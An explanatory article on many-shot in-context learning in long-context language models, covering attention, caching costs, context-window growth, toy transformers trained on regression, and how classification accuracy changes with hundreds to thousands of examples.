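# Many-shot in-context learning in long-context language models

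## What in-context learning is and what long prompts changed

In-context learning is a language model's improvement on a task due to material in its prompt, without any change to its weights (the billions of numbers set during training). The material is usually a list of worked examples, called demonstrations or shots, each pairing an input with its correct output. Few-shot prompting uses a handful of demonstrations, while many-shot prompting uses dozens to thousands. Many-shot prompting became practical only when developers increased the amount of text a model can process at once, from about 2,000 tokens in OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) to around a million in the leading models of late 2026.

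### Tokens, prediction and the prompt

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes. It can be a single character such as "z" or a whole word such as "cat", and long words split into several tokens. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives the rule of thumb that a token is about four characters and 100 tokens make 60 to 80 English words. A model's vocabulary is the full set of tokens it can use.

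Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. To produce text, the surrounding software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights so that it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a very large body of text. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, using supervised examples or reinforcement learning, but the loop that produces text stays the same.

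A prompt with three demonstrations of a classification task could look like this:

```
Review: The plot drags and the ending makes no sense.
Sentiment: negative

Review: I laughed from the first scene to the last.
Sentiment: positive

Review: Two hours of my life I will not get back.
Sentiment: negative

Review: A warm, clever film with a superb cast.
Sentiment:
```

The model receives all of this as a single sequence of fewer than a hundred tokens. It returns a probability for each token that could follow the last colon, and any competent model will rank "positive" near the top. Without the three demonstrations, the last two lines could reasonably continue with "very good", "10/10" or a new sentence about the cast.

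Experimenters who know the possible labels in advance often skip the free writing. Li, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning with Many Demonstration Examples*, set out the usual procedure. They join the demonstrations into one sequence *s*, put the new input *x* and a candidate label *y* into the same template, and compute the probability of the result for each candidate. The predicted label is the likeliest:

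ŷ = arg max over *y* of P(template(*x*, *y*) | *s*)

For the film review this means comparing "positive" with "negative" and taking the higher, even if some third word would have beaten both.

The main alternative is fine-tuning. An engineer runs the examples through the model, measures the error (typically the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it) and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. These changes persist even when the prompt is empty. Demonstrations leave the weights unchanged and affect the model only while they are in the prompt, so a developer can serve any number of customers with different tasks from one set of weights. Customers cannot fine-tune some of the strongest models. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's own specification of that model, lists fine-tuning as unsupported.

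### Attention

Since the weights do not change, information from the demonstrations has to reach the final position while the model is running. In a transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models, attention carries information from one position to another. Each token draws on the tokens before it in proportion to their relevance.

In more detail, the model computes three vectors (lists of numbers) for each token: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. For the token at position *t*, it multiplies the query with the key of every position up to *t*, turns the products into positive weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

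output at *t* = Σ *a*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, where *a*ᵢ = exp(*q*ₜ·*k*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*q*ₜ·*k*ⱼ), with both sums over positions 1 to *t*

(Most models also divide each product by a constant.) "Relevance" is only the size of that product, and training sets the weights that produce the queries and keys. In the film example, attention at the last colon could fall mainly on the three earlier labels or on the label whose review most resembles the new one. A transformer repeats this operation many times. The larger of the two models that Li and colleagues trained has 1.3 billion weights, which is small by present standards, but it has 24 layers with 32 parallel attention units in each, so one unit could find labels while another compares reviews.

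The formula also shows why long prompts take so much computation. A prompt of *n* tokens requires about *n*²/2 products for each attention unit. A million-token prompt is 488 times as long as GPT-3's 2,048-token window and needs roughly 240,000 times as many products. Developers reduce this computation in various ways, such as by interleaving layers that attend to the whole context with layers that attend only within a sliding window, which is 1,024 tokens long in Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B.

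### Caching, and what a long prompt costs

Because a token draws only on earlier tokens, the keys and values of the demonstrations do not depend on the question that follows them. The software can therefore process a fixed set of demonstrations once, cache their keys and values, and reuse them for every new question. Caching works only if the demonstrations come first and stay identical, since editing one changes the computation for everything after it. Google's developer guide *Long context* recommends putting the question at the end of a long prompt anyway, because answers are usually better that way.

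Caching makes reusing demonstrations much cheaper. For Anthropic's strongest public model, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million tokens for fresh input and $0.20 for reading from the cache, and Anthropic's *Claude Platform* lists $10 for writing to the cache. At these prices, 1,000 demonstrations of 800 tokens each, or 800,000 tokens in all, add $6.40 to every question without caching. With caching, they add $8.00 to the first question and $0.16 to each one after that. Over a hundred questions, the demonstrations cost $640 without caching and $23.84 with it, provided the questions arrive before the stored copy expires. These totals exclude the price of the questions and answers.

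Even with caching, a long prompt makes each generated token more expensive, because every new token must attend to the whole stored sequence. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, measured this added cost on three open-weight models running on rented cloud hardware. Generating a token in a 256,000-token window rather than a 16,000-token one cost 3.6 times as much for GLM 5.2, 5.6 times for Kimi K2.6 and 7 times for Qwen 3 Coder Next. Retail prices often do not reflect this difference, but OpenAI doubles the input price of GPT-6 Astra for any request with more than 272,000 input tokens.

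Belcak and colleagues question whether anyone needs long contexts. In their experiments, frontier models lost little or no accuracy when software frequently condensed a task's history into a short context. This seriously challenges the need for long contexts in coding agents and in answering questions about long documents, which make up most of their tests. The challenge is weaker for many-shot prompting, because the model is meant to learn from the examples, and a summary of them would have to contain the rule it is supposed to find.

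### From 2,000 tokens to a million

The context window is the largest amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can process at once. GPT-3's was 2,048 tokens, and Li and colleagues note that Meta's OPT and Google's PaLM had the same limit. Experiments generally used no more than about 32 demonstrations. To test more, Li and colleagues had to train their own model, using a form of attention that needs less computation and compresses distant text. They trained it on sequences of 8,192 tokens, ran it on inputs of up to 256,000 tokens, and tried as many as 2,000 demonstrations.

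Commercial context windows then grew quickly. In early 2023 they usually held about 4,000 tokens. According to Google, they next reached 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and then 1 million with its own Gemini models, the first to accept that many.

Growth in the largest context windows has since slowed, and the leading developers now offer windows of similar size. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra a window of 1,050,000 tokens. Anthropic's Chinese documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1 与 Claude Mythos 5.1* lists 1 million for Claude Fable 5.2 in its comparison of current models. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), lists up to 1 million for that model. Open-weight models vary more. Belcak and colleagues list 1 million for GLM 5.2 but 256,000 for Kimi K2.6 and 200,000 for MiniMax M2.7. They estimate that *War and Peace* is about 753,000 tokens long, so the largest windows can hold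 the whole novel.

The number of demonstrations that fit in a prompt depends on their length. A short labelled sentence takes about 25 tokens, while a mathematics problem with a full solution, or an article with its summary, can easily take 800.

| Context window | Demonstrations of 25 tokens | Demonstrations of 800 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 160 | 5 |
| 128,000 tokens | 5,120 | 160 |
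| 1,000,000 tokens | 40,000 | 1,250 |

Even the old context windows could hold a few dozen to a hundred or so short classification examples. Long windows made the bigger difference for tasks with long examples, which had been limited to five.

These are upper bounds because the question, any instructions and the answer also need space. OpenAI, for example, caps the input to GPT-6 Astra at 922,000 tokens to leave 128,000 for output. The amount of text per token also varies between models. In Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a million tokens corresponds to roughly 555,000 words, against about 750,000 for the company's models before Claude Opus 4.7, so a window of the same size now holds about a quarter fewer examples. Google writes of scaling to "hundreds of thousands" of examples, which would leave at most ten tokens per example in a million-token window.

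A model also may not make good use of everything that fits in its context window. Google reports that Gemini models find a single planted fact in a long text about 99% of the time, but that accuracy falls, sometimes considerably, when they must find several. Models could have the same problem with tasks that require evidence from hundreds of demonstrations at once.

### Recognising a task and learning one

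Demonstrations can help in different ways. The film reviews above are a case of task recognition, in which the model uses the demonstrations to identify a task it already knows from training. Pretraining text is full of reviews with ratings attached, and any large model can tell praise from complaint. The three examples only show that the user wants the sentiment, written as one lower-case word.

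Suppose a warehouse marks each parcel A if its weight in kilograms is greater than the number of days until delivery, and B otherwise. The prompt lists parcels with their weights, delivery times and marks, but doesn't state the rule. The rule is private, so no training text could have taught the model what A and B mean in this warehouse. If the model marks new parcels correctly by working out the comparison, it is doing task learning, which means using demonstrations to acquire an input-output rule it did not already have.

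Real tasks usually depend on both the prompt and training. Google illustrated what long context windows allow with Kalamang, a Papuan language with fewer than 200 speakers. Given a 500-page grammar, a dictionary and about 400 parallel sentences (sentences paired with their translations) in the prompt, Gemini translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. It had to get the vocabulary almost entirely from the prompt, while its general skill at translating and reading a grammar book came from training.

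The distinction matters for many-shot prompting because task recognition should need only a few examples. Three reviews are enough to identify sentiment labelling, and another thousand should add little. Harder tasks may take more examples to identify, but on some tasks accuracy is still rising at several hundred examples, which recognition does not easily explain.

A model can improve with more demonstrations without learning a rule. With thousands of parcels in the prompt, nearly every new parcel will resemble one already there. The model could attend to the closest match and copy its mark, and it would be right most of the time without ever comparing a weight with a delivery time. This method, called lookup, becomes more accurate as demonstrations accumulate. In aggregation, the model instead combines many demonstrations into a rule that does not appear in any of them. The two methods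 can give different answers for unusual parcels. A parcel of 900 kilograms due in 850 days has no near neighbour in a list of ordinary parcels, so only the rule reliably gives its mark.

The central question about many-shot prompting is whether its gains come from a general procedure for learning from examples, which would carry over to tasks unlike anything in training, or whether large models are mostly using knowledge from training and looking up information in the prompt. Some researchers have studied the general procedure directly by training small transformers from scratch on regression problems, where the correct method is known and they can check the model's predictions against it.

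## What small transformers learn when trained on regression

Regression is the task of predicting a number from other numbers. Toy models are small transformers trained only on artificial regression problems. They can learn a new linear function from a few dozen examples almost as accurately as the best method, but mainly when the function and inputs are similar in size to those in their training data.

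### Training on random linear functions

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, designed the experiment that much later work builds on. For each task, a program randomly draws a hidden vector *w* of 20 numbers and a series of inputs *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, each also a vector of 20 numbers. All these numbers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The program then computes each output as *y*ᵢ = *w*·*x*ᵢ, by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. With two entries instead of 20, *w* = (3, −1) turns the input (2, 5) into 3×2 − 1×5 = 1. The prompt lists input-output pairs followed by a new input, and the model has to predict the new input's output without being given *w*.

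The model had 12 layers and 9.5 million weights. It trained on 32 million prompts, each with a new *w*. Training minimized the squared error of its prediction after every pair, so one model learned to predict from any number of pairs up to 40. Garg and colleagues then froze the weights and tested the model on new vectors, scaling the error so that always answering zero gives an error of 1.

Twenty pairs give 20 equations in 20 unknowns, just enough to determine *w*. Least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear function, therefore has zero error from 20 pairs onwards. The transformer's error was 0.02 at 20 pairs and 0.0006 at 40. With fewer than 20 pairs, no method can fully recover *w*, and the transformer again did about as well as least squares.

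Garg and colleagues considered whether the model could have memorised so many training vectors that one was always close enough. They calculated that picking the best of the 32 million vectors would leave an error of about 0.2, hundreds of times the model's measured error. They also trained a model on only 10,000 vectors. The best of those would leave an error of about 0.5, yet this model did nearly as well as the original.

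Copying from similar examples does not explain the result either; in the terms of the previous section, the model was aggregating. One test fixed the sign of each coordinate across all the examples, so the new input almost always lay in a different region from every example. The model's error at 40 pairs rose only to 0.004, while a method that averages the nearest examples did far worse.

The same training method also worked for nonlinear functions, with a separate model for each kind. On random decision trees, a transformer had an error of 0.12 after 100 examples, against 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used program for fitting trees. Giving XGBoost only the signs of the inputs, which are all that these trees depend on, reduced its error to 0.31. The comparison somewhat favors the transformer, because it had trained on millions of trees of exactly this kind, while XGBoost starts from scratch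 each time. But this prior training is also what makes in-context learning useful, because training on many related tasks can produce a better learner for the next one.

### Least squares, ridge regression and one gradient step

The *n* example inputs form the rows of a matrix *X*, and the outputs form a column *y*. Each method the transformer might be using computes an estimate *ŵ* of the hidden vector from *X* and *y*, then predicts *ŵ*·*x* for the new input *x*.

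Least squares picks the *ŵ* that minimises the sum of squared errors on the examples:

*ŵ* = (*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*y*

The last part, *X*ᵀ*y*, is the sum of *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ over the examples. The matrix *X*ᵀ*X* measures how large the coordinates of the inputs are and how much they vary together, and multiplying by its inverse corrects for this. With fewer examples than dimensions, the inverse does not exist and many vectors fit perfectly, so the usual convention is to take the shortest one.

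Ridge regression adds a penalty for large estimates:

*ŵ* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + *λI*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*y*

where *I* is the identity matrix and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. This helps when the outputs contain random noise, since least squares would partly fit the noise. If the entries of *w* have variance *τ*² and the noise has variance *σ*², both normally distributed, then *λ* = *σ*²/*τ*² gives the lowest expected error that any method can reach.

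Gradient descent avoids the inverse. It starts from a guess, usually zero, and repeatedly moves it in the direction that reduces the error on the examples:

*ŵ* ← *ŵ* + *η* Σ (*y*ᵢ − *ŵ*·*x*ᵢ)*x*ᵢ

Here *η* is the learning rate. Fine-tuning updates billions of weights in the same way, but this problem has only 20 numbers to adjust. If the initial guess is zero, the first step gives *ŵ* = *η* Σ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, which is the least-squares formula with *η* in place of the inverse matrix.

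### How attention can compute a gradient step

After one gradient step from zero, the prediction for a new input *x* is

*ŷ* = *η* Σ *y*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ·*x*)

This has nearly the same form as attention, except that attention uses softmax to turn the products of queries and keys into positive weights summing to one. Linear attention leaves out softmax, so its output is Σ (*q*·*k*ᵢ)*v*ᵢ. If the query is the new input, the keys are the example inputs and the values are the example outputs times *η*, linear attention computes exactly the prediction above. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues proved this for both zero and nonzero starting guesses in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022).

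In the examples (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), the hidden rule is to double the input. For the new input 4, the products of output, input and new input are 2×1×4 = 8, 4×2×4 = 32 and 6×3×4 = 72, which sum to 112. With a learning rate of 1/14, the prediction is 112/14 = 8, which is correct.

The learning rate in this example happened to suit the inputs, however. In one dimension, *X*ᵀ*X* is the sum of the squared inputs, here 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, so dividing by 14 gives the least-squares solution. Suppose the attention layer's weights fix the learning rate at 1/14 and the next prompt has inputs 1, 2 and 2 with the same rule. Their squares sum to 9, so the prediction for the input 4 is 72/14, or about 5.1.

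In two dimensions one step can fail at every learning rate. Let *w* = (1, 1) and let the example inputs be (1, 0) and (1, 1), so that the outputs are 1 and 2. The step goes in the direction

1×(1, 0) + 2×(1, 1) = (3, 2)

and no multiple of (3, 2) equals (1, 1). Both inputs have a 1 in the first coordinate, so that coordinate gets too much credit. Least squares corrects for the overlap. Here *X*ᵀ*X* has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), and applying the inverse to (3, 2) gives (3 − 2, −3 + 4) = (1, 1).

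More steps also help, though slowly. With a learning rate of 1/3, the first step gives (1, 0.67), the second (1.11, 0.78) and the third (1.11, 0.81). A transformer can take one step in each layer even though its weights never change, because it can update the data instead. The first layer replaces the outputs 1 and 2 with the remaining errors, 0 and 1/3, and the next layer fits those errors.

A single layer can also do somewhat better than plain gradient descent. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, write the layer's main term as a learned matrix times the average of *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. Training can set this matrix close to the inverse of the average *X*ᵀ*X*/*n* across prompts, which is called preconditioning. This corrects for overlap that all prompts share, but not for chance overlap in a particular prompt, which averages out only slowly.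 In Garg and colleagues' set-up, a short calculation gives the error of one step with the best learning rate as (*d* + 1)/(*n* + *d* + 1), where *d* is the dimension. For 40 examples in 20 dimensions that is 0.34, far higher than the 0.0006 that their 12-layer transformer achieved.

### What trained models compute

Von Oswald and colleagues had proved that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. To check, they trained a single layer of linear attention on ten-dimensional regression problems without noise. Its predictions matched those of one gradient step almost perfectly. After a simple rescaling, its weights also matched the ones in the proof, and a model with weights halfway between the two sets performed equally well. These results are strong evidence that this very small model learns to carry out a step of gradient descent.

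Deeper models of the same kind beat plain gradient descent. Those with two and five layers closely matched a variant that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step to reduce the overlap between coordinates. The match was worse with softmax attention. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings on linear attention "to only explain a limited part of a complex process".

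Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) compared standard transformers' predictions with those of several textbook methods in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*. On eight-dimensional problems without noise, a 16-layer model's predictions differed from those of least squares by less than 0.01 in squared error for almost any number of examples. When there were too few examples to determine *w*, its predictions matched those of the shortest vector that fit the examples. When they added noise, ridge regression matched the model's behaviour best, and the best-fitting *λ* was the optimal value *σ*²/*τ*² at each noise level they tried.

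The algorithm that best matched a model also depended on how many layers the model had. A one-layer model best matched one gradient step, though not closely. Models with two to four layers best matched ridge regression, and those with eight or more best matched least squares.

Two different methods can give the same predictions, so Akyürek and colleagues also examined the models' internal vectors. They trained small networks, called probes, to read specific quantities from these vectors. The probes could recover *X*ᵀ*y* from around layer 7 and the least-squares *ŵ* from around layer 12, which matches the order of calculation in the formula. This suggests that the model follows the formula, but a probe shows only that a quantity is present, not that the model uses it to make the prediction. The model also stored both quantities in a nonlinear form, unlike in the proofs.

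Lu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was no clear consensus on which algorithm deep transformers use. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they use a relative of Newton's method instead of gradient descent. Gradient descent reduces the remaining error by a roughly constant factor at each step, while Newton's method roughly squares it, going from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.0001. This explanation is attractive because a 12-layer model has room for few steps, and the two-dimensional example above shows how little a few plain gradient steps can achieve.

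Later theory has studied models closer to real transformers and added further candidates for what they learn. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) analyses one layer of softmax attention with two or more heads. When trained on regression, the layer approximates a corrected form of gradient descent, and its error is within a constant factor of the best possible. It also handles prompts longer than those in training better than linear attention does.

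*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) addresses the division problem in the first worked example, where the right learning rate depended on the prompt. It shows that layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales a vector by its own size, can do the division, so a transformer can compute the exact least-squares answer for a simple regression. This was the main mechanism in some trained models, though something else in the model improved the fit further. A later version, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026), gives a construction for attention that only looks backwards, as in a language model.

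There are now also proofs that training reaches these solutions, at least in simplified settings. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) lists several, including a proof that a trained softmax transformer performs ridge regression when all tasks share a fixed set of underlying features.

In other settings, transformers learn to look up matching examples. Li, Duan and Liang (2025), in *Provable In-Context Learning of Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, study one layer of softmax attention on nonlinear functions whose inputs cluster around a limited set of points. They prove that during training, the attention from a new input gradually concentrates on the examples that belong to the same point, so the prediction becomes the average output of those examples. This works because the prompts in their analysis are long enough to contain every point many times. By contrast, a random input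 in 20 dimensions has no close match among 40 examples, so a model has to combine examples to do well. The data and training objective determine which method a transformer learns.

### How many tasks the training data must contain

Garg and colleagues gave their main model a new *w* in every prompt. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when training repeats a fixed number of tasks, *M*. They drew *M* random eight-dimensional vectors, trained on noisy prompts that used only those vectors, and tested on new vectors.

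If those *M* vectors are the only ones that ever occur, the best strategy is to work out which of them produced the prompt. The ideal predictor gives each vector *w*⁽ᵐ⁾ a posterior probability, meaning its probability once the examples are taken into account, and predicts with the weighted average:

*ŵ* = Σ *p*ₘ*w*⁽ᵐ⁾, where *p*ₘ is proportional to exp(−Σ (*y*ᵢ − *w*⁽ᵐ⁾·*x*ᵢ)² / 2*σ*²)

This is task recognition in its purest form. Ridge regression, which is optimal when *w* can be any vector, is task learning.

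The recogniser and ridge regression behave very differently on a new task. Suppose a one-dimensional model was trained only on *w* = 1 and *w* = 4, with Raventós and colleagues' noise variance of 0.25, and the prompt is again (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6). The squared errors sum to 14 for *w* = 1 and 56 for *w* = 4. The recogniser therefore puts practically all the probability on *w* = 1 and predicts 4 for the new input 4. Ridge regression predicts 7.9, close to the true value of 8. More examples of the same kind would further increase the probability that the recogniser assigns to the wrong weight, *w* = 1.

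The transformers that Raventós and colleagues trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the recogniser, doing very well on the training vectors and poorly on new ones. As the number of tasks increased, the transformers' predictions moved towards those of ridge regression, and with tens of thousands of tasks they matched it on new vectors.

The change became sharper with more training. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more prompts from the same tasks made the model more like the recogniser and worse at new tasks. Above the threshold, it made the model more like ridge regression, which is surprising because the recogniser would still have had a lower training error. Raventós and colleagues suspect something in the training process favours the more general solution, but they did not identify it.

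The threshold was about 2¹⁴ tasks in eight dimensions, 2¹⁵ in 16 and 2¹⁶ in 32, roughly doubling each time the dimension doubled. The number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible vectors grows exponentially with dimension, so the training tasks don't need to include anything close to the new task. The threshold was lower for a smaller model, at 2¹¹ to 2¹² tasks, presumably because it has less capacity to memorise.

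Lu and colleagues later derived a similar transition mathematically for linear attention, occurring when the number of tasks is proportional to the dimension. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) also found a shift from memorising to generalising in every setting it examined, including one based on drawing balls from urns.

The threshold seems to be more than a result of stopping training too early, at least for a model of a given size. Models below it often generalise early in training and turn to the memorised tasks later, so models above it might have done the same with longer training. But when Raventós and colleagues quadrupled the training of their smaller model, its threshold did not move. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) adds evidence from small transformers trained to predict random sequences. With more than about 256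 sequence-generating rules, the model could memorise only some of them, and an extrapolation suggests that beyond roughly 5,000 it would never memorise any.

### Outside the training range

New vectors drawn from the training distribution are unfamiliar only in a limited sense. In *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) tested more than 30 small transformers on linear functions, *f*(*x*) = *ax* + *b*, with larger values than in training. In the main experiments, *a*, *b* and *x* had standard deviation 1 during training, and they increased the standard deviation *σ* of *a* and *b* for the test.

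| *σ* of slope and intercept in the test | Squared error, 12-layer transformer | Squared error, always answering zero | Squared error, least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 19.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 52.2 | 0 |
| 10 | 73.5 | 199.3 | 0 |

At *σ* = 10, these models' error was more than a third of what they would get by always answering zero, even though two points determine a line and the models had up to 40. Naim and colleagues traced this to "boundary values", upper and lower limits that the predictions did not cross, near the largest and smallest values in training. Training on a wider range moved the limits outwards but made the predictions less precise.

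These results are stronger evidence against the textbook accounts than they may seem. In least squares, ridge regression with a fixed *λ* and gradient descent from zero, doubling every output in the prompt doubles the prediction. If the transformer used one of these methods, larger slopes and intercepts would increase its squared error only in proportion to the error from answering zero. In the table, the ratio of the two errors rises from 2% at *σ* = 3 to 37% at *σ* = 10, so the transformer behaved like these methods only within a certain range.

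*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by changing only the distribution of the outputs. This change should barely affect gradient descent, but it badly hurt the performance of a 12-layer transformer.

Gradient descent with a learning rate suited to small inputs overshoots on large ones, and von Oswald and colleagues found that their trained layer deteriorated along with it. This failure would be expected if the layer performs gradient descent, but not if it computes least squares. Garg and colleagues' model was also more sensitive to the scale of the inputs than to that of the hidden vector *w*. Tripling the inputs raised its error at 40 pairs from 0.0006 to 0.58, while tripling *w* raised it only to 0.028. They describe the model as fairly robust, which is compatible with Naim and colleagues' table, where the error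 is still small at *σ* = 3.

*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that accuracy is nearly perfect within the training distribution but falls abruptly after a moderate shift. It suggests that this happens because attention can narrow to a small part of the prompt when the inputs are unfamiliar, so the model loses most of its evidence.

*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review, treats these failures as counterexamples to the claim that good in-context regression proves that a model has learned a general procedure. That seems right, but the failures don't undermine the findings about new vectors within the training range, where memorisation cannot explain the accuracy. Small transformers learn something that generalises beyond their training tasks, though not as widely as the formulas in a statistics textbook.

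### Efficiency with many examples

Most of these experiments used 40 examples or fewer. Many-shot prompting depends on whether a model keeps learning from new examples when it already has plenty, which Joo and Klabjan (2025) measured in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*. Their functions were sums of up to ten sine and cosine waves, plus noise, so the learner had to infer both the number of waves and their sizes. They trained transformers on prompts with 50 examples and tested them with up to 100.

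To reach a low level of accuracy, which took about 19 examples on average, the transformer needed at most 10% more examples than the best possible method. To reach its highest accuracy, it needed about 45% more. Its error kept falling as it saw more examples, but the gap between its predictions and the optimal ones stopped shrinking after a few examples. Some simpler statistical methods did worse than the transformer with few examples but better with many.

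Joo and Klabjan explain this by splitting the transformer's error into the error that even the best method would make, which falls as examples accumulate, and the transformer's own excess error, which does not go away. Suppose the first part is 1/√*n* after *n* examples and the excess is a constant 0.01. To bring the total error down to 0.1, the best method needs 100 examples and the transformer needs 124. To bring it down to 0.02, the best method needs 2,500 and the transformer needs 10,000. A small excess error thus makes little difference when few examples are needed, but it greatly increases the number needed for high accuracy.

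Their conclusion that the inefficiency is intrinsic to in-context learning goes further than their evidence. Their theorem assumes that the excess error stays above some minimum, and the evidence for that assumption comes from small models. Larger models and longer training prompts reduced the excess error without changing the shape of its curve, so scale might make the problem negligible in practice without removing it.

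The excess error rose sharply when prompts were more than twice as long as the training prompts. A frontier model with a context window of a million tokens could face the same problem if long lists of examples were rare in its training data. The length of training prompts can also affect which algorithm is best. Ott (2025) proves in *Context Collapse* that the optimal weights of a tiny two-layer linear transformer with shared weights change form once prompts contain 15 examples.

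### Predictions for pretrained models

A pretrained language model was trained on text, so nobody can write down its training tasks or the best possible prediction. But if it learns from demonstrations as the successful toy models do, its behaviour should have certain properties that researchers can check without examining its internals.

If a model learns the rule from the examples, its error should keep falling as the number of examples grows. For linear regression, *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) gives the best achievable excess error, above the noise, as roughly *dσ*²/*n*, so ten times as many examples should reduce it tenfold. Lookup improves much more slowly in high dimensions, because the distance to the nearest example shrinks roughly as *n* to the power −1/*d*. In 20 dimensions, halving the squared error takes about twice as many examples for a method that finds the rule and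 about a thousand times as many for one that copies the nearest example. Task recognition should improve very quickly and then stop. However, a curve that flattens isn't enough to identify task recognition, because Joo and Klabjan's persistent excess error would also flatten it.

If a transformer uses least squares, ridge regression or gradient steps on the whole prompt, the order of the examples should not matter, because these methods use sums over the examples. Order does affect some toy models. When Naim and colleagues sorted the examples by input, the error of a 12-layer model at *σ* = 10 fell from 73.9 to 58.6, though at *σ* = 4 it rose slightly. A model that is sensitive to order could still be learning, since a method that updates its estimate after each example also depends on order. Akyürek and colleagues tested one such method and found that it matched their transformers less well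 than least squares did.

If the model is doing regression, every example should also contribute, so removing one of a thousand should change the prediction slightly, whether that example is near the query or far from it. Under lookup, removing the closest match would change the prediction a lot, and removing a distant example would not change it. Measuring attention is not enough to test this, because Naim and colleagues found that attention in their models was spread almost evenly over the prompt after the first pair, and those models still failed outside the training range.

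Finally, the model should succeed on functions unlike any in its training data. This is the most informative test and the hardest to carry out, because Raventós and colleagues' threshold depends on the number of distinct tasks in training, and it is unclear how to count tasks in a large text corpus. Experimenters can invent functions that are unlikely to appear in the corpus, or rescale the outputs of a familiar function and check that the predictions scale with them. The test has to cover a wide range of numbers, because Naim and colleagues' models would pass it for small values but fail it for large ones.

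## How accuracy changes from ten examples to thousands

On tasks with dozens of labels, the accuracy of pretrained language models usually rises for several hundred examples or more before it levels off. When there are only two or three labels, accuracy often levels off after a few dozen examples, and some models get worse as the prompt grows longer.

### Classification with 6 to 151 labels

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) measured such curves in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, using five datasets of short labelled texts. TREC sorts questions by the kind of answer they ask for, such as a place or a person, and comes in versions with 6 and 50 labels. NLU, Banking-77 and Clinic-150 sort requests by what the user wants, with labels such as "lost or stolen card". The models had about 7 billion weights each, and three were versions of Meta's Llama 2 with context windows of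 4,000, 32,000 and 80,000 tokens. Bertsch and colleagues filled prompts with random examples, averaged results over ten shuffles of the training data, and tested on 250 texts from each dataset.

Going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised the accuracy of the 80,000-token Llama 2 by 36.8 points on average. The table gives this model's best accuracy with up to 2,000 examples and the number of examples it needed to reach 95% of it.

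| Dataset | Labels | Best accuracy | Examples needed for 95% of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 90.0% | 75 |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 77.2% | 500 |
| NLU | 68 | 87.5% | 500 |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 88.1% | 750 |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 89.3% | 1,000 |

The original Llama 2 could fit only about 100 Banking-77 examples in its 4,000-token window and reached 56.4% accuracy. Experiments with short windows therefore stopped while accuracy was still rising steeply.

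Accuracy rises partly because a short prompt often has no example with the correct label. If all 77 labels in Banking-77 were equally common, the correct one would appear among ten random examples 12% of the time, among 100 examples 73% of the time, and among 500 almost always. With six labels, ten examples would include the correct one 84% of the time. Missing labels cannot explain the whole rise, because the model was still more than 5% below its best accuracy on Banking-77 with 500 examples. Its later gains came from more examples of labels it had already seen.

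Bertsch and colleagues tested the effect of the number of labels by randomly removing half of them. The 80,000-token model then levelled off at 23% of the window instead of 50% on Clinic-150, and at 29% instead of 43% on Banking-77. On TREC-fine it levelled off later, at 32% instead of 25%, so the number of labels is only part of the explanation. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotion, similarly found that deciding between two labels took 16 to 32 examples, while classification into many categories kept improving without a clear end.

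Longer outputs also improved slightly. On SAMSum, a dataset of chat conversations paired with short summaries, scores rose up to at least 250 examples, with each pair taking about 168 tokens. The scores use BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a generated summary with that of a human one. Llama 2 with a 4,000-token context window scored 79.8, but no model in the study scored above 82.0 with random examples. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2025) tested 12 models in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* and also found that summarization and classification improve with more examples.

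### Knowing the permitted labels

In their main experiments, Bertsch and colleagues used constrained decoding, which blocks every token that could not lead to a valid label. They did not use it when they tested two much larger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, on Clinic-150 with 50 to 3,000 examples. Accuracy kept rising as the number of examples passed the usual few-shot range, but it levelled off early. Part of the gain came from the models producing fewer invalid labels, and the number of invalid labels kept falling after accuracy stopped rising.

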